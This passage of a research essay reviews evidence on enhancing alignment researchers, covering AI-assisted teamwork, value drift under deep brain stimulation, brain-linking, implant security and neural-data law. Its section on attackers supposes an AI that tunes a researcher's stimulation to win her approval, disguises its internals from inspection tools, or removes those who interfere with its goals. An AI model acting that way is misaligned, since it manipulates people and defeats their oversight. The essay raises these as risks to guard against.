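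*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which 776 employees spent a day in 2024 developing ideas for new products. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI produced ideas that were 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI produced ideas that were 0.37 better, and pairs with AI produced ideas that were 0.39 better.

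So the AI helped at least as much as a colleague did, and adding a colleague to someone who already had the AI raised the average quality very little. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an idea in the top tenth, so the second person may have mattered more for the best ideas. But these ideas came from a company workshop, and a good employee could have had one of the best on a good day. The experiment didn't test problems that no one in the company could solve.

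*Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems* (2026) describes a few days' work by one person and a team of AI agents on an unsolved problem about how large a certain ratio can be. The agents ran in a loop, trying a candidate, measuring it and trying again. They beat the earlier record of AlphaEvolve, a Google AI system that searches for better algorithms and constructions. The problem suits this kind of loop very well because a computer can score every candidate immediately. This is only one person's account, and without a run by the agents alone, we can't tell how much the person added. It may be more accurate to think of the AI as the researcher.

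### More output, or harder problems?

Most of these studies measure how well people do on average, or how often they do very well. Someone who thinks alignment is too hard for anyone alive needs to know whether a group can solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone. Those measures can fail to answer that question, and simple arithmetic shows when.

If each of n people works separately and has a chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is

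1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 63%. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, it is only 0.01%. Adding people therefore helps mainly with problems that someone already had a fair chance of solving.

Sharing ideas can do much more, even if nobody in the group becomes any cleverer. Suppose a problem needs two separate insights, and each occurs independently to one person in a hundred. The chance that a given person has both is 1 in 10,000, so 100 people working separately have about a 1% chance of success. If they tell each other everything, the two insights can come from different people. The chance that at least one of them has a given insight is about 63%, so the chance that the group has both is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%.

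This is the best case for organising researchers well, and it is roughly what Gowers hoped for. People also need to recognise a good idea when they hear it and see how the two insights fit together, which may take someone who understands the whole problem. If nobody alive would think of one of the insights, the chance of success is zero, however freely people share ideas.

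## Clinical reports of changed personality and values

A method that made researchers more capable could still do harm if it changed what they cared about in ways they would not have endorsed beforehand (value drift).

Value drift is easy to confuse with learning. Suppose a researcher who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe abandons a method because an experiment shows that it fails. Her plans have changed, but she still wants to prevent a catastrophe. If she instead abandons the method because catastrophes no longer bother her, her values have drifted.

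Moods also change what people want, but usually only temporarily. Someone in a manic episode may give away their savings and be horrified a month later, when their values are much the same as they were before the episode.

Some people want their values to change. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who washes for hours every day would be glad to care less about germs. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* notes that a change in personality may be an unwanted side effect in a movement disorder but part of recovery in OCD. According to *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, some clinicians think DBS for severe depression has failed if it leaves the patient's personality unchanged.

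Whether a change counts as drift therefore depends on what the earlier person would think of it. Ideally, we would tell the researcher before her operation everything she will learn afterwards, and ask whether she approves of the person she will become. Nobody can do that, so the evidence has to be indirect.

Evidence about changes in personality and values has to come from medicine, because no implant has yet enhanced anyone's thinking on the scale that advocates hope for. The largest body of evidence concerns deep brain stimulation (DBS) for Parkinson's disease. Surgeons usually place the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. One part of it helps control movement, but neighbouring parts are involved in emotion and motivation, and the current can spread to them.

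### What patients and their families describe

*Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (Lellis, Menacho Herbas and da Silva, 2024) reviews 11 studies and describes some dramatic cases, including a 64-year-old man who became manic and psychotic after his doctors began stimulating a lower part of the subthalamic nucleus to treat his remaining symptoms. They switched the stimulation off, but the mania lasted another six weeks, and he needed hospital treatment with lithium and an antipsychotic drug. The doctors then gradually reintroduced stimulation, which controlled his movement symptoms without bringing the mania back.

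Other patients recovered faster. One man became manic within 24 hours of a change in his settings and improved over three days after his doctors moved the stimulation higher. Another man had only hypomania, which was largely under control 48 hours after his doctors reduced the stimulation from 130 pulses a second to five. Some manic patients gambled or drove dangerously.

Families describe less dramatic changes. In *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives reported that the patient had become impulsive, irritable, selfish, emotional or withdrawn. One man's relative said he now cried as soon as a film became emotional, which he had never done before. Some of these changes disappeared after a few months and others remained.

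Relationships can also improve. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which patients' partners reported better relationships even though the patients were less active.

### How often does it happen?

The review by Lellis and colleagues lists mania or hypomania at 45.4%, which is the share of studies that mentioned it (five of 11), not the share of patients. Those five studies describe six patients in total. Six of the 11 studies were case reports, which doctors tend to publish because something unusual happened, so a collection of them shows what is possible but can't be used to estimate the risk.

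Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, searched more than 1,500 articles and argued that ethicists had come to treat it as established that DBS changes personality, identity or the sense of self, though few studies of actual patients supported this. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, disagree with some of their conclusions but accept that such changes seem fairly rare. They also repeat Gilbert and colleagues' most damaging finding, that none of the eight first-hand studies of the question had a control group.

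A control group matters because Parkinson's disease can itself cause depression, apathy and poor judgement, and it gets worse with time. A patient who changes in the two years after an operation might have changed anyway.

The best comparison comes from EARLYSTIM, a trial in Germany and France that randomly assigned 251 patients to DBS plus drugs or to drugs alone. *Neurostimulation for Parkinson's Disease with Early Motor Complications* (Schuepbach, Rau and colleagues, 2013) reports how many patients had each problem over two years. Impulse-control disorders include compulsive gambling, spending, eating and sexual behaviour.

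| Problem | DBS plus drugs (124 patients) | Drugs alone (127 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse-control disorder, serious | 1 | 5 |
| Impulse-control disorder, moderate or severe but not classed as serious | 18 | 15 |
| Psychosis or hallucinations, serious | 0 | 6 |
| Depression, serious | 6 | 1 |
| Suicide | 2 | 1 |

These numbers don't suggest that DBS makes people more impulsive overall. Serious impulse-control disorders were rarer with DBS and moderate ones slightly more common, but both differences could easily be chance. Serious depression was more common with DBS even though average mood was no worse, so a few people can do badly even when the average looks reassuring.

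Lhommee, Wojtecki and Czernecki (2018) analysed the same patients' behaviour in more detail in *Behavioural outcomes of subthalamic stimulation and medical therapy versus medical therapy alone*. Impulsive and overexcited behaviour fell by 1.26 points on their scale with DBS and rose by 1.12 points on drugs alone, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Doctors started nine patients on antipsychotic drugs in the group without DBS and one in the DBS group.

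The benefit may not come from DBS itself, because patients who had the operation could take less medicine. Their average dose fell by 39%, while the dose in the other group rose by 21%. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of stimulation from the effect of the difference in medicine. Patients and doctors also knew who had the implant, which could have affected the behaviour ratings. The trial also excluded people with dementia, acute psychosis or severe depression, so the risk may be higher in less carefully chosen patients.

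None of these studies measures values very well. Wilt and colleagues separate three layers of personality: broad traits such as extraversion, more specific things such as goals and moral attitudes, and the story people tell about their own lives. Most studies have looked at traits and found little evidence of change, although many were too small to detect anything but a strong effect. Very few have looked at goals and values. A patient could come to care much less about honesty but still score the same for impulsiveness and agreeableness, and most of these studies would not detect the change.

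It is also unclear whether the clinical evidence overstates or understates the risk to healthy researchers. They would have no degenerative disease and would probably not be taking dopamine drugs, which should make them safer. But doctors treating Parkinson's disease try to keep the current away from circuits for emotion and judgement, while an implant meant to improve reasoning might have to target those circuits. For example, when Widge's team used DBS to speed up difficult responses, they chose a site where stimulation can cause hypomania.

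### Drugs that make some people want to gamble

Parkinson's drugs are a cleaner example of a treatment that changes what people want. The disease destroys neurons that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and motivation. Levodopa, the standard drug, replaces the missing dopamine, while dopamine agonists imitate it. Both can make some patients gamble, overspend, gorge on sweets, or become intensely interested in sex or obsessed with a hobby.

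Daniel Weintraub and colleagues studied impulse-control disorders in 3,090 North American patients with Parkinson's disease in 2010. About 5% had a gambling problem and nearly 6% bought things compulsively. Among patients taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had at least one impulse-control disorder, compared with 6.9% of those not taking one. Many in the second group were taking levodopa, another Parkinson's drug. In a 2013 study, Weintraub's team found that newly diagnosed patients who had not started any of these drugs reported such symptoms about as often as healthy people, so the disease alone seems unlikely to explain them.

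The comparison isn't perfect, because doctors decide who gets an agonist and tend to choose younger patients, who may be more likely to gamble anyway. But EARLYSTIM supports the same conclusion. Impulsive behaviour increased in the group whose doses rose and decreased in the group whose doses fell.

If the drug causes the whole difference of about ten percentage points, it gives about one patient in ten a new compulsion. That rate is high enough to worry anyone planning to enhance a few hundred researchers, even though these drugs are only meant to help people move. The drugs also leave patients' intelligence largely intact. Someone with a drug-induced gambling habit can still plan, argue and hide losses from a spouse, and the wish to gamble feels like any other wish.

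These compulsions are also easy to recognise. A gambling problem, for example, shows up on a bank statement. People might never notice a slightly greater taste for risk or slightly less concern for others.

### Does switching it off bring the old person back?

Advocates of implants can reply that a device can be switched off. Pugh and colleagues agree that this is an advantage over older operations, in which surgeons destroyed a small piece of brain. But they point out that a drug dose wears off, so patients regularly find out what they are like with less of the drug and have to choose to take the next dose. DBS runs continuously, so patients have to choose to stop it, and they make that choice while the current is on. If a patient wants to continue when the device is on but wants to stop when it is off, the doctors have to decide which wish to follow.

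Stopping stimulation doesn't always end the effect either, as in the case of the man with six weeks of mania. A 2026 paper in *Nature Neuroscience* suggests one way that effects could last. The researchers stimulated a site that surgeons use to treat severe depression, and afterwards found more of the cells that make myelin, the fatty coating on nerve fibres. Mount Sinai's *Deep Brain Stimulation Remodels Brain Wiring* (2026) calls this the first direct evidence that DBS can remodel white matter.

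The experiment was very small, with only three macaque monkeys. Two received stimulation for six weeks, while the third had the operation but no current (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists discover deep brain stimulation physically reshapes the brain’s information superhighway*). In the stimulated monkeys, the coating thickened in a pathway some distance from the electrode. The monkeys were healthy, so in that respect they are more like researchers than patients are.

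The researchers scanned the monkeys straight after the six weeks and then examined their brain tissue, so the study can't show whether the wiring would have returned to normal. They are now looking for similar changes in people. A lasting physical change wouldn't necessarily be harmful, since learning a skill can also alter white matter, but the possibility is a reason not to promise volunteers that switching the device off will undo all its effects.

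What someone learns or decides while using a device will also outlast its use. Suppose an implant makes a researcher overconfident for a year, during which she joins a different lab and persuades ten colleagues that a safety test is unnecessary. Switching off the implant may restore her caution, but it won't change her colleagues' minds.

Losing an implant can also be a harm in itself. A 2023 paper by Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook, *How I Became Myself After Merging with a Computer*, describes an Australian woman with severe epilepsy. Her implant recorded her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely, so she could take medicine in time and go out without fear. She came to feel that the device was part of her. When NeuroVista, the company that made it, ran out of money, she had to have the implant removed, although she wanted to keep it. She felt she had lost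 part of herself.

Her implant didn't stimulate her brain, so a device can change someone's sense of self just by giving them information they learn to rely on. Before the operation she would surely have welcomed the confidence it gave her, so this probably wasn't value drift. The harm came from removing the implant. An alignment researcher who did her best work with an implant might feel much the same about losing it, and would then have a strong reason to insist that it was doing her no harm.

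### What drift might look like in an alignment researcher

Imagine a researcher who joins an AI lab because she fears companies will build systems they can't control. She gets an implant that helps her concentrate and work faster. Over the next year, she starts to find capabilities research more exciting than safety research. She becomes impatient with slow checks and recommends releasing a model she would once have held back. She says she used to be timid and now understands the technology better.

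She may be right, since someone who reasons better should sometimes discover that an old fear was mistaken. If she can point to an experiment that changed her mind, and unenhanced colleagues also find it convincing, learning is the more likely explanation. It would be more worrying if her new attitude appeared soon after a change in the device's settings, or if she also began to drive faster and spend more.

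If an implant changed a researcher's personality or values, her partner might notice first, having many chances at home to compare her with how she used to be. Colleagues are better placed to judge her research, but they may have joined after the operation, or have implants themselves and be changing in the same way. Her employer sees her output, but a lab that profits from faster releases might be pleased with the change.

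She may be the last to notice the change, because she has to judge her new values by those same values, and they will probably seem reasonable to her. Stimulation might also make it harder for her to see that other people are alarmed. Lellis and colleagues cite an experiment with 14 Parkinson's patients in which those who had DBS were worse at recognising negative emotions in faces.

A simple calculation shows how little her own reassurance is worth. Suppose that one in ten researchers with this implant drifts. When asked, 95% of those who haven't drifted say they are fine, and so do 85% of those who have. After hearing that she is fine, we should lower the chance that she has drifted only from 10% to

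(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 9%.

If she says that something is wrong, the chance rises to 25%. These figures are invented, but the pattern is the same whenever people who have drifted feel nearly as well as people who haven't. Asking her is still worthwhile, because we learn much more from a complaint than from a reassurance.

### Safeguards for one person

The simplest precaution is to turn the device up slowly. This worked for the man with mania, and Yudkowsky and Soares also want any enhancement to be gradual. Slow activation gives doctors a chance to catch a problem such as mania while it is still mild. It is less useful for detecting a change that takes years, because the patient seems almost the same from one month to the next. Doctors would have to keep comparing the patient with how he or she was before the operation. They would also have to repeat the whole process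 after every important change in the settings. One of Lellis and colleagues' patients, for example, became hypomanic after his doctors moved the stimulation to a lower site two years after his operation.

Comparing her with her earlier self requires a record of what she valued. Ordinary personality tests are a poor choice because they ask about traits researchers picked in advance. Wilt and colleagues favour asking patients which goals matter to them and having them rate those goals again during treatment. In one study using this method, some goals became more important to patients after DBS and others less, so the method can detect changes that a trait questionnaire would miss.

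Before getting an implant, an alignment researcher could write down what evidence would make her stop a training run, what she would refuse to do for money, and which of her opinions she would be alarmed to lose. She could seal a copy so that later comparisons don't depend on her memory. But her answers ought to change as the field learns more, so some colleagues without implants should answer the same questions each year. If willingness to release a risky model rises by 5 percentage points among these colleagues and by 20 among researchers with implants, the extra 15 points need an explanation. Measuring this would take a fairly large group, since individual opinions vary a lot from year to year.

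This record also becomes less reliable the more the enhancement succeeds. A much more able researcher could remember her earlier answers and repeat them. She might do this to deceive, or just because she thinks the test is silly and doesn't want to lose her implant. Her decisions, such as which projects she chooses and which risks she reports, would be harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire.

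Outside observers can watch for those decisions. Wilt and colleagues recommend collecting the views of patients, caregivers and clinicians, since each sees something the others miss. A researcher's observers should include someone who knew her well before the operation and someone who gains nothing from her work. They would still find it hard to judge an argument that only she was clever enough to produce, just as they would with an AI system's solution to alignment. This should be easier with a person, especially one who is only modestly enhanced, because observers start with a good idea of what humans want.

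Observers also need the power to act. The researcher could agree before the operation that if two of three observers are worried, her doctors will switch the device off for a month and then ask her again. This would give her the break that a drug user gets when a dose wears off. It would also bind her to a decision she might later bitterly oppose, and doctors may be unwilling to enforce it on a competent adult who objects. A milder agreement would let her keep the implant but take her off decisions about releasing models until the observers were satisfied. This seems easier to defend, since nobody has a right to a role in those decisions.

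A reversible device makes all of these precautions more useful, but only if somebody maintains it. After what happened to NeuroVista's patient, a lab that wanted its staff to have implants should set aside money for repairs, replacement and removal in case the manufacturer fails.

No one has tested this set of safeguards on healthy people. The medical evidence gives some reason to expect that they would catch mania and compulsive gambling, but it provides almost no information about whether they would catch a gradual loss of concern for other people.

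### Education, ageing and ambition change people too

Defenders of enhancement can fairly object that we don't demand any of this from people without implants. Students leave university with different politics. People often become more cautious with age, or care less about strangers once they have children. A young researcher who joins an AI company to make it safer may, after five years of promotions and rising share prices, sincerely believe that the company should move faster. Many of these people would not have endorsed the change beforehand, so by the definition used here their values have drifted.

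The objection is strong, because any change after an implant should be compared with the drift that would have happened anyway. If 10% of implanted researchers lost their commitment to safety over five years and 10% of their colleagues did too, the implant would not be the cause. Pugh and colleagues make a related point about DBS. They think that whether a change in a patient should concern us matters more than whether the current caused it directly or through the patient's improved health.

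There are still reasons to be more careful with a device. Stimulation could change what someone wants without giving them any reason to consider, whereas a student can argue with a teacher and reject what they say. Stimulation can also cause mania within a day, which leaves family and colleagues little time to respond, while ambition usually takes years to change someone. And if a whole team uses the same implant with the same settings, its members may all change in the same way.

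Money can have the same effect on a team, and every AI company already uses it. Written commitments and outside observers would make sense for researchers with large shareholdings, whether or not they ever get an implant.

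## What linking minds could do to identity, judgement and security

When one researcher has an implant, colleagues without one can check whether she has changed by comparing her with the person they knew before. A rich link between her brain and theirs would weaken that check, because they might all change together. Current brain-to-brain devices carry about one bit at a time, so nobody has faced this problem yet. The closest evidence comes from people whose brain hemispheres were surgically disconnected, and from one pair of conjoined twins whose brains are connected.

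### One brain cut in two

Surgeons have treated some severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, which joins the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what the eyes see on the opposite side and mostly controls the opposite hand. Speech usually depends on the left half.

de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, describe an experiment with a patient called Joe. Researchers flashed the word "Texas" on his left, where only his right hemisphere could pick it up, and his left hand drew a cowboy hat. He had no idea why. Zohny and Savulescu (2024), in *When Two Become One*, recall a boy whom researchers asked about his future in a way that reached one hemisphere at a time. With his right hemisphere he answered that he wanted to be a racing driver, and with his left, a draughtsman.

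Other findings don't fit the conclusion that these patients have two minds. The patients behave normally in everyday life and say they feel the same as before. Wherever a light flashes in their view, they can report its location with either hand or in words. One patient's scores depended on which side a picture appeared, but not on whether the patient answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech. If each hemisphere had its own mind and its own hand, the choice of hand should have affected the scores.

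Some information probably crosses through deeper connections that surgeons leave intact. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side, and patients may learn to cue themselves with tiny movements of the eyes or face. De Haan and colleagues, who come from both sides of the dispute, agree that the evidence can't yet settle whether a patient has one mind, two, or something in between. They suggest asking patients to choose freely among four things to imagine, and using a scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere. Two independent minds would make the same choice only about a quarter of the time.

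The brain's hemispheres may need only a small part of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting them, to share information. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared three patients whose corpus callosum surgeons had cut completely with a man who still had about a centimetre of it, at the back. They expected only visual information to pass between his hemispheres, but he did as well on every test, including touch and language, as someone with an intact corpus callosum would. The other three showed the usual disconnection between hemispheres.

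This is only limited evidence that a modest number of wires could join two brains. The corpus callosum is roughly seven centimetres long and has 200 million or more fibres, so a centimetre of it would hold around 30 million if they were evenly spread. Those fibres also connected two halves of a brain that had developed together, and the man had almost six years to adapt before the first tests, whereas two adult strangers would start with neither advantage.

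### The Hogan twins

Tatiana and Krista Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head. A thin band of tissue connects their brains at the thalamus, a relay for most of the senses. *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) collects reports about them. With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can say what Krista's eyes are seeing. Krista dislikes ketchup and tries to stop Tatiana eating it. When Tatiana hurt herself sledging, Krista said she had felt it but that it didn't hurt. Their mother says she has never seen one of them happy when the other wasn't.

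The published evidence is very thin. Cochrane found no thorough first-hand scientific report and had to rely on newspaper articles and television documentaries, whose makers choose the most entertaining moments. The most detailed article was Dominus's *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* in the New York Times. In The Week's *A bond like no other*, the family describes Tatiana silently fetching a cup and handing it to Krista, who drinks, but the reporter never saw this happen.

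The twins also say that they talk to each other in their heads. Cochrane proposes a simple test: they silently agree on a number between one and a thousand, then say it aloud together. Four years later, Zohny and Savulescu knew of no one who had tested the claim.

Cochrane thinks the twins probably share some experiences while remaining two people. They have different tastes, they sometimes fight, and one can sleep while the other is awake. If Cochrane is right, two brains can exchange a good deal without the two people becoming one. But it is risky to generalise from one pair, whose connection formed before birth.

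### Could two researchers become one mind?

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) argue in three steps that a large enough link between brains would merge people, the reverse of what a split-brain operation does.

1. A normal brain consists of two hemispheres joined by the corpus callosum, and has one conscious train of thought.
2. Cutting the corpus callosum produces two minds, each with its own knowledge, preferences and attention.
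3. So joining two brains with a similar number of connections, probably at least millions, should produce one mind with access to the knowledge of both.

De Haan and colleagues consider the second step unsettled. The third step assumes that two brains could learn each other's signals as well as two hemispheres do, but nobody has shown that adult brains can.

Sotala and Valpola's best example of the benefits is an economist who merges minds with a physicist. The two fields may be connected in a way that only someone who knew both deeply would notice, and conversation would not easily reveal it because neither person knows what to ask the other. An alignment researcher and a neuroscientist could be in the same position. Finding such connections is the strongest reason to want to link minds in this way.

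Sotala and Valpola expect directly joined brains to have only one focus of attention, so two linked researchers could work on only one problem at a time instead of two. They propose avoiding this with an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that could link several people while each kept a separate train of thought. They admit that their argument skips many details of how to build one.

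Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, ask whether merging would be desirable. They distinguish rational unity, in which people share beliefs, goals and plans, from phenomenological unity, in which people share experiences. Close couples and good teams have some rational unity. Danaher and Petersen mainly defend the extreme case, in which the members no longer matter morally as individuals.

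A first, modest argument is that people's moral views have changed enormously, as with slavery, so we should be open to the possibility that some of our present views are wrong, including the priority that Western societies give to the individual. This seems right, but it gives us equal reason to be open to the possibility that individuals matter more than we think.

Danaher and Petersen defend merging minds on grounds of intimacy, problem-solving, impartiality and meaning. They argue that a merged group would have no barrier between people who love each other and no separate selves for its members to favour, and that it might give them a part in something larger that outlives them. The problem-solving argument matters most for research. Danaher and Petersen argue that individuals achieve little without shared knowledge and that breakthroughs increasingly need large teams. They conclude that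 we will need more rational unity, perhaps enough to count as a hivemind.

Sharing knowledge doesn't mean that a team's members should think as one. That knowledge came from separate people who tried different things and argued about the results. A team needs enough unity to work on the same project, but also someone who will say so if the project is failing.

### Who is responsible, and can anyone leave?

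If a lab linked five researchers and they together approved the release of a model that turned out to be dangerous, it might be unclear whether they had acted jointly. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that people act jointly only if each intends that they do so and all of them know this about each other. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) argues that linked people might not meet these conditions. Its example is the three monkeys at Duke who moved a virtual arm together, apparently without knowing that the others existed. In a network of thousands, with an algorithm combining everyone's signals, perhaps nobody would feel that they had made the decision.

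Lyreskog and colleagues conclude that we need new concepts of collective agency and responsibility, especially for what they call MacroMinds, in which many brains send and receive directly in all directions. But the ordinary concept of responsibility may cover more cases than they suggest. Drivers can cause a traffic jam without forming a collective agent. And if a lab knows that a linked group will make decisions nobody can trace, we can hold the lab responsible for letting it decide.

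Zohny and Savulescu, who also worked on *Merging Minds*, think existing medical ethics is adequate as long as each person still has identifiable interests. They see no reason to force anyone to keep sharing experiences if one partner wants to end a merger and the other doesn't. Danaher and Petersen also want members to be free to withdraw while they remain individuals. They compare a complete merger to euthanasia, which some people think a person can rationally choose, and suggest trying a moderate merger first.

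A right to leave a linked mind may be hard to use. Sotala and Valpola point out that after a separation, neither person would have access to knowledge held in the other's brain. A researcher who had relied on her partner's mathematics for five years might be unable to do her job after leaving. She could write instructions beforehand to disconnect her if her core values change, but, as with a single implant, she may later oppose them. With linked brains, her closest colleague's values may have drifted too.

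One partner could also dominate the other. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a man who stimulates his partner's brain whenever she starts to doubt their relationship, so that she mistakes the effect for her own feelings. They add that such manipulation might be easier to prove than ordinary coercive control if the law required the software to keep a record and warn her of unauthorised use.

### Why independent mistakes are valuable

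Even if everyone stays free and distinct, a link could make a group's judgement worse by leading its members to make the same errors. When people estimate something separately, some guess too high and others too low, so averaging their estimates cancels much of the error, but it can't cancel an error they all share.

Suppose n people make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

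n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent people. With no correlation, ten people are worth ten. At a correlation of 0.2 they are worth 3.6, and at 0.5 only 1.8. Adding people hardly helps, since even a hundred people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 4.8, and no number of them is worth more than five.

If a link raised the correlation between ten researchers' errors from 0.2 to 0.5, each person's errors would have to shrink by 29% to keep the group's average as accurate as before. Nobody knows how a link would change these numbers. The Hogan twins' shared moods are a reason for concern, though, because a researcher who came to share her colleague's excitement about an idea would be poorly placed to check it.

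Lorenz and colleagues tested a much weaker kind of link in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They paid 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as its population density, five times in a row. Between rounds, some students saw the other group members' estimates or their average, while others saw neither. Seeing this information made people's estimates more alike without making the group more accurate. It also made people more confident, which would be a particular problem in alignment research, where researchers worry about fooling themselves.

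Later experiments found more benefit in exchanging estimates. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) put people in networks of 40 and showed them the average estimate of their neighbours. When everyone had the same number of neighbours, the group's average became more accurate, because people who were further from the truth tended to revise more. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's opinion, whether it was right or wrong.

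Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked more than 5,000 people at a live event in Buenos Aires to answer general-knowledge questions alone. Many of them then discussed the questions in groups of five. Averaging the conclusions of four groups gave better answers than averaging the first guesses of the entire crowd.

Sharing views can improve a group's judgement when people have first made up their own minds and no one dominates. A lab can arrange both conditions without any hardware. A brain link would be most useful if it carried people's reasons, since colleagues can check them. The greatest danger would be a link that carried only a feeling of certainty.

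### Attackers, and AI systems that can stimulate

A device that can alter brain activity could let an attacker do the same. In 2008 researchers showed that they could reprogram an implanted heart defibrillator by radio. *Brainjacking* (Pycroft et al., 2016) considers what a similar attack on a brain stimulator might do. A crude attack could switch the stimulator off or drain its battery. An attacker who knew more about the patient might cause pain or change the patient's mood or impulses. Better security has drawbacks, because encryption uses battery power and doctors may need access in an emergency.

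An alignment researcher would be an unusually attractive target for attackers, because making the person who approves new models slightly less cautious could do more damage than stealing her files.

The attacker could also be the AI system that a researcher is studying. niplav argues that people evolved dealing with manipulative talk but never with interference in their neurons, so they may have no defence against such interference. Limiting the AI to a few bits and one brain region might not be enough, and would make the link less useful. niplav also doubts that merging with an unaligned system would restrain it, because the system would have a reason to remove anyone who could interfere with its goals.

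Present-day stimulation is too crude to insert a belief, but doctors have accidentally caused mania with one badly placed current. An AI system that adjusts a researcher's stimulation and earns a reward whenever she reports being satisfied with its work could learn by trial and error which settings make her easy to satisfy. It would not need to understand her brain to do this.

Read-only devices avoid this particular danger, which is a strong argument for preferring them, but they don't make manipulation impossible. An AI could learn about the researcher's psychology from the recordings. niplav points out that it could also arrange its own internals so that her inspection tools displayed something misleading, though this would work just as well on a researcher using an ordinary screen.

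### What a recording gives away

Reading brain signals can also expose private information. In 2012 Martinovic and colleagues showed people pictures of things like bank cards and digits while recording from cheap EEG headsets. Because the brain responds differently to something familiar, the recordings reduced the uncertainty about private facts, such as a person's bank, by roughly 15 to 40% without the volunteers having to say anything.

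Decoding brain activity in more detail still requires the person's cooperation. In 2023, Jerry Tang and Alexander Huth's team used functional MRI to reconstruct the gist of stories, but they had to train the decoder for many hours on each person, and people could defeat it by thinking about something else. Better implants may make cooperation less necessary.

Linking minds also complicates consent. Zohny and Savulescu describe two partners who share an experience that one wants to discuss and the other wants to keep private. They think we can handle this much as we do when friends share a secret. That would be harder at an AI lab, where a researcher might pass on confidential work without choosing to.

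### Could BCIs make a dictatorship permanent?

Jack Rafferty argued in *A New X-Risk Factor* (2020) that BCIs could help a totalitarian government last indefinitely. The economist Bryan Caplan made a related argument about technology and totalitarianism in 2008.

1. Totalitarian governments have fallen or softened because of dissent at home, pressure from abroad, or new leaders who believed less than the old ones.
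2. With BCIs, rulers could detect disloyalty before anyone acted on it, and perhaps change it.
3. That would remove the threats from dissent and from unreliable successors. If the government also ruled the whole world, there would be no pressure from abroad.
4. Such a government might never end, which would be a catastrophe comparable to extinction.

A dictator mainly has to fear soldiers and officials, and could make an implant or a regular brain scan a condition of their promotion. This weakens the objection that nobody could force brain surgery on billions of people and that phones and cameras are much cheaper.

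Inaccuracy is a better objection, but a limited one. If a loyalty test that is right 95% of the time were used on 100,000 officials, 100 of whom were plotting, it would catch 95 plotters and accuse 4,995 loyal people. That would hurt a government that needed competent officials, though Stalin's might not have cared.

The fourth step also needs a world government, which BCIs do little to bring about. The argument therefore seems weak as a prediction, but reasonable as a warning about which devices to build first. Implants for a few hundred volunteers wouldn't create such a government. Reliable ways to detect and change loyalty would be much more useful to one, and a lab might well want them for its own enhanced staff.

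### The rules so far

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its preamble mentions brain-machine interfaces as one possible means of doing this. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which calls for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought and warns against using the technology to monitor employees.

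American states have concentrated on protecting neural data. Colorado and California extended privacy protection to it in 2024, Montana's law took effect in October 2025, and Connecticut's followed in July 2026. Manufacturers of medical implants have to show the Food and Drug Administration how they will find and fix security flaws, and the agency updated its cybersecurity guidance in June 2025.

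These rules work best against companies that sell brain recordings or ship insecure implants. The state privacy laws mostly cover what businesses do with data, so they do little to regulate stimulation and don't restrain governments. UNESCO's recommendation isn't binding, and the EU's ban exempts military and national-security uses, where a government would be most tempted to test people's loyalty.

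## Whether more able researchers would make AI safer

An implant that made researchers much better at their work could make AI more dangerous, even if it left their values unchanged and was secure against hackers, because capabilities researchers would want one too.

TsviBT has argued both sides in two essays on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and existential risk (X-risk). *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025) gives reasons to think amplification would lower the risk of human extinction from AI, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026) gives reasons to think it would raise that risk. TsviBT doesn't believe everything in the second essay but finds some of it troubling. Both essays assume that unaligned advanced AI would kill everyone, so their arguments matter less to a reader who doubts this.

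### A race between two kinds of research

Differential technological development means speeding up technologies that make people safer while holding back dangerous ones. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. By that standard, amplifying researchers' abilities is good if it helps alignment more than capabilities.

Suppose that building dangerous AI takes C units of work and companies do c units a year, while solving alignment takes A units and alignment researchers do a units a year. Alignment comes first if

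A/a < C/c.

If everyone becomes twice as productive, both sides halve, and whichever field was going to finish first still does.

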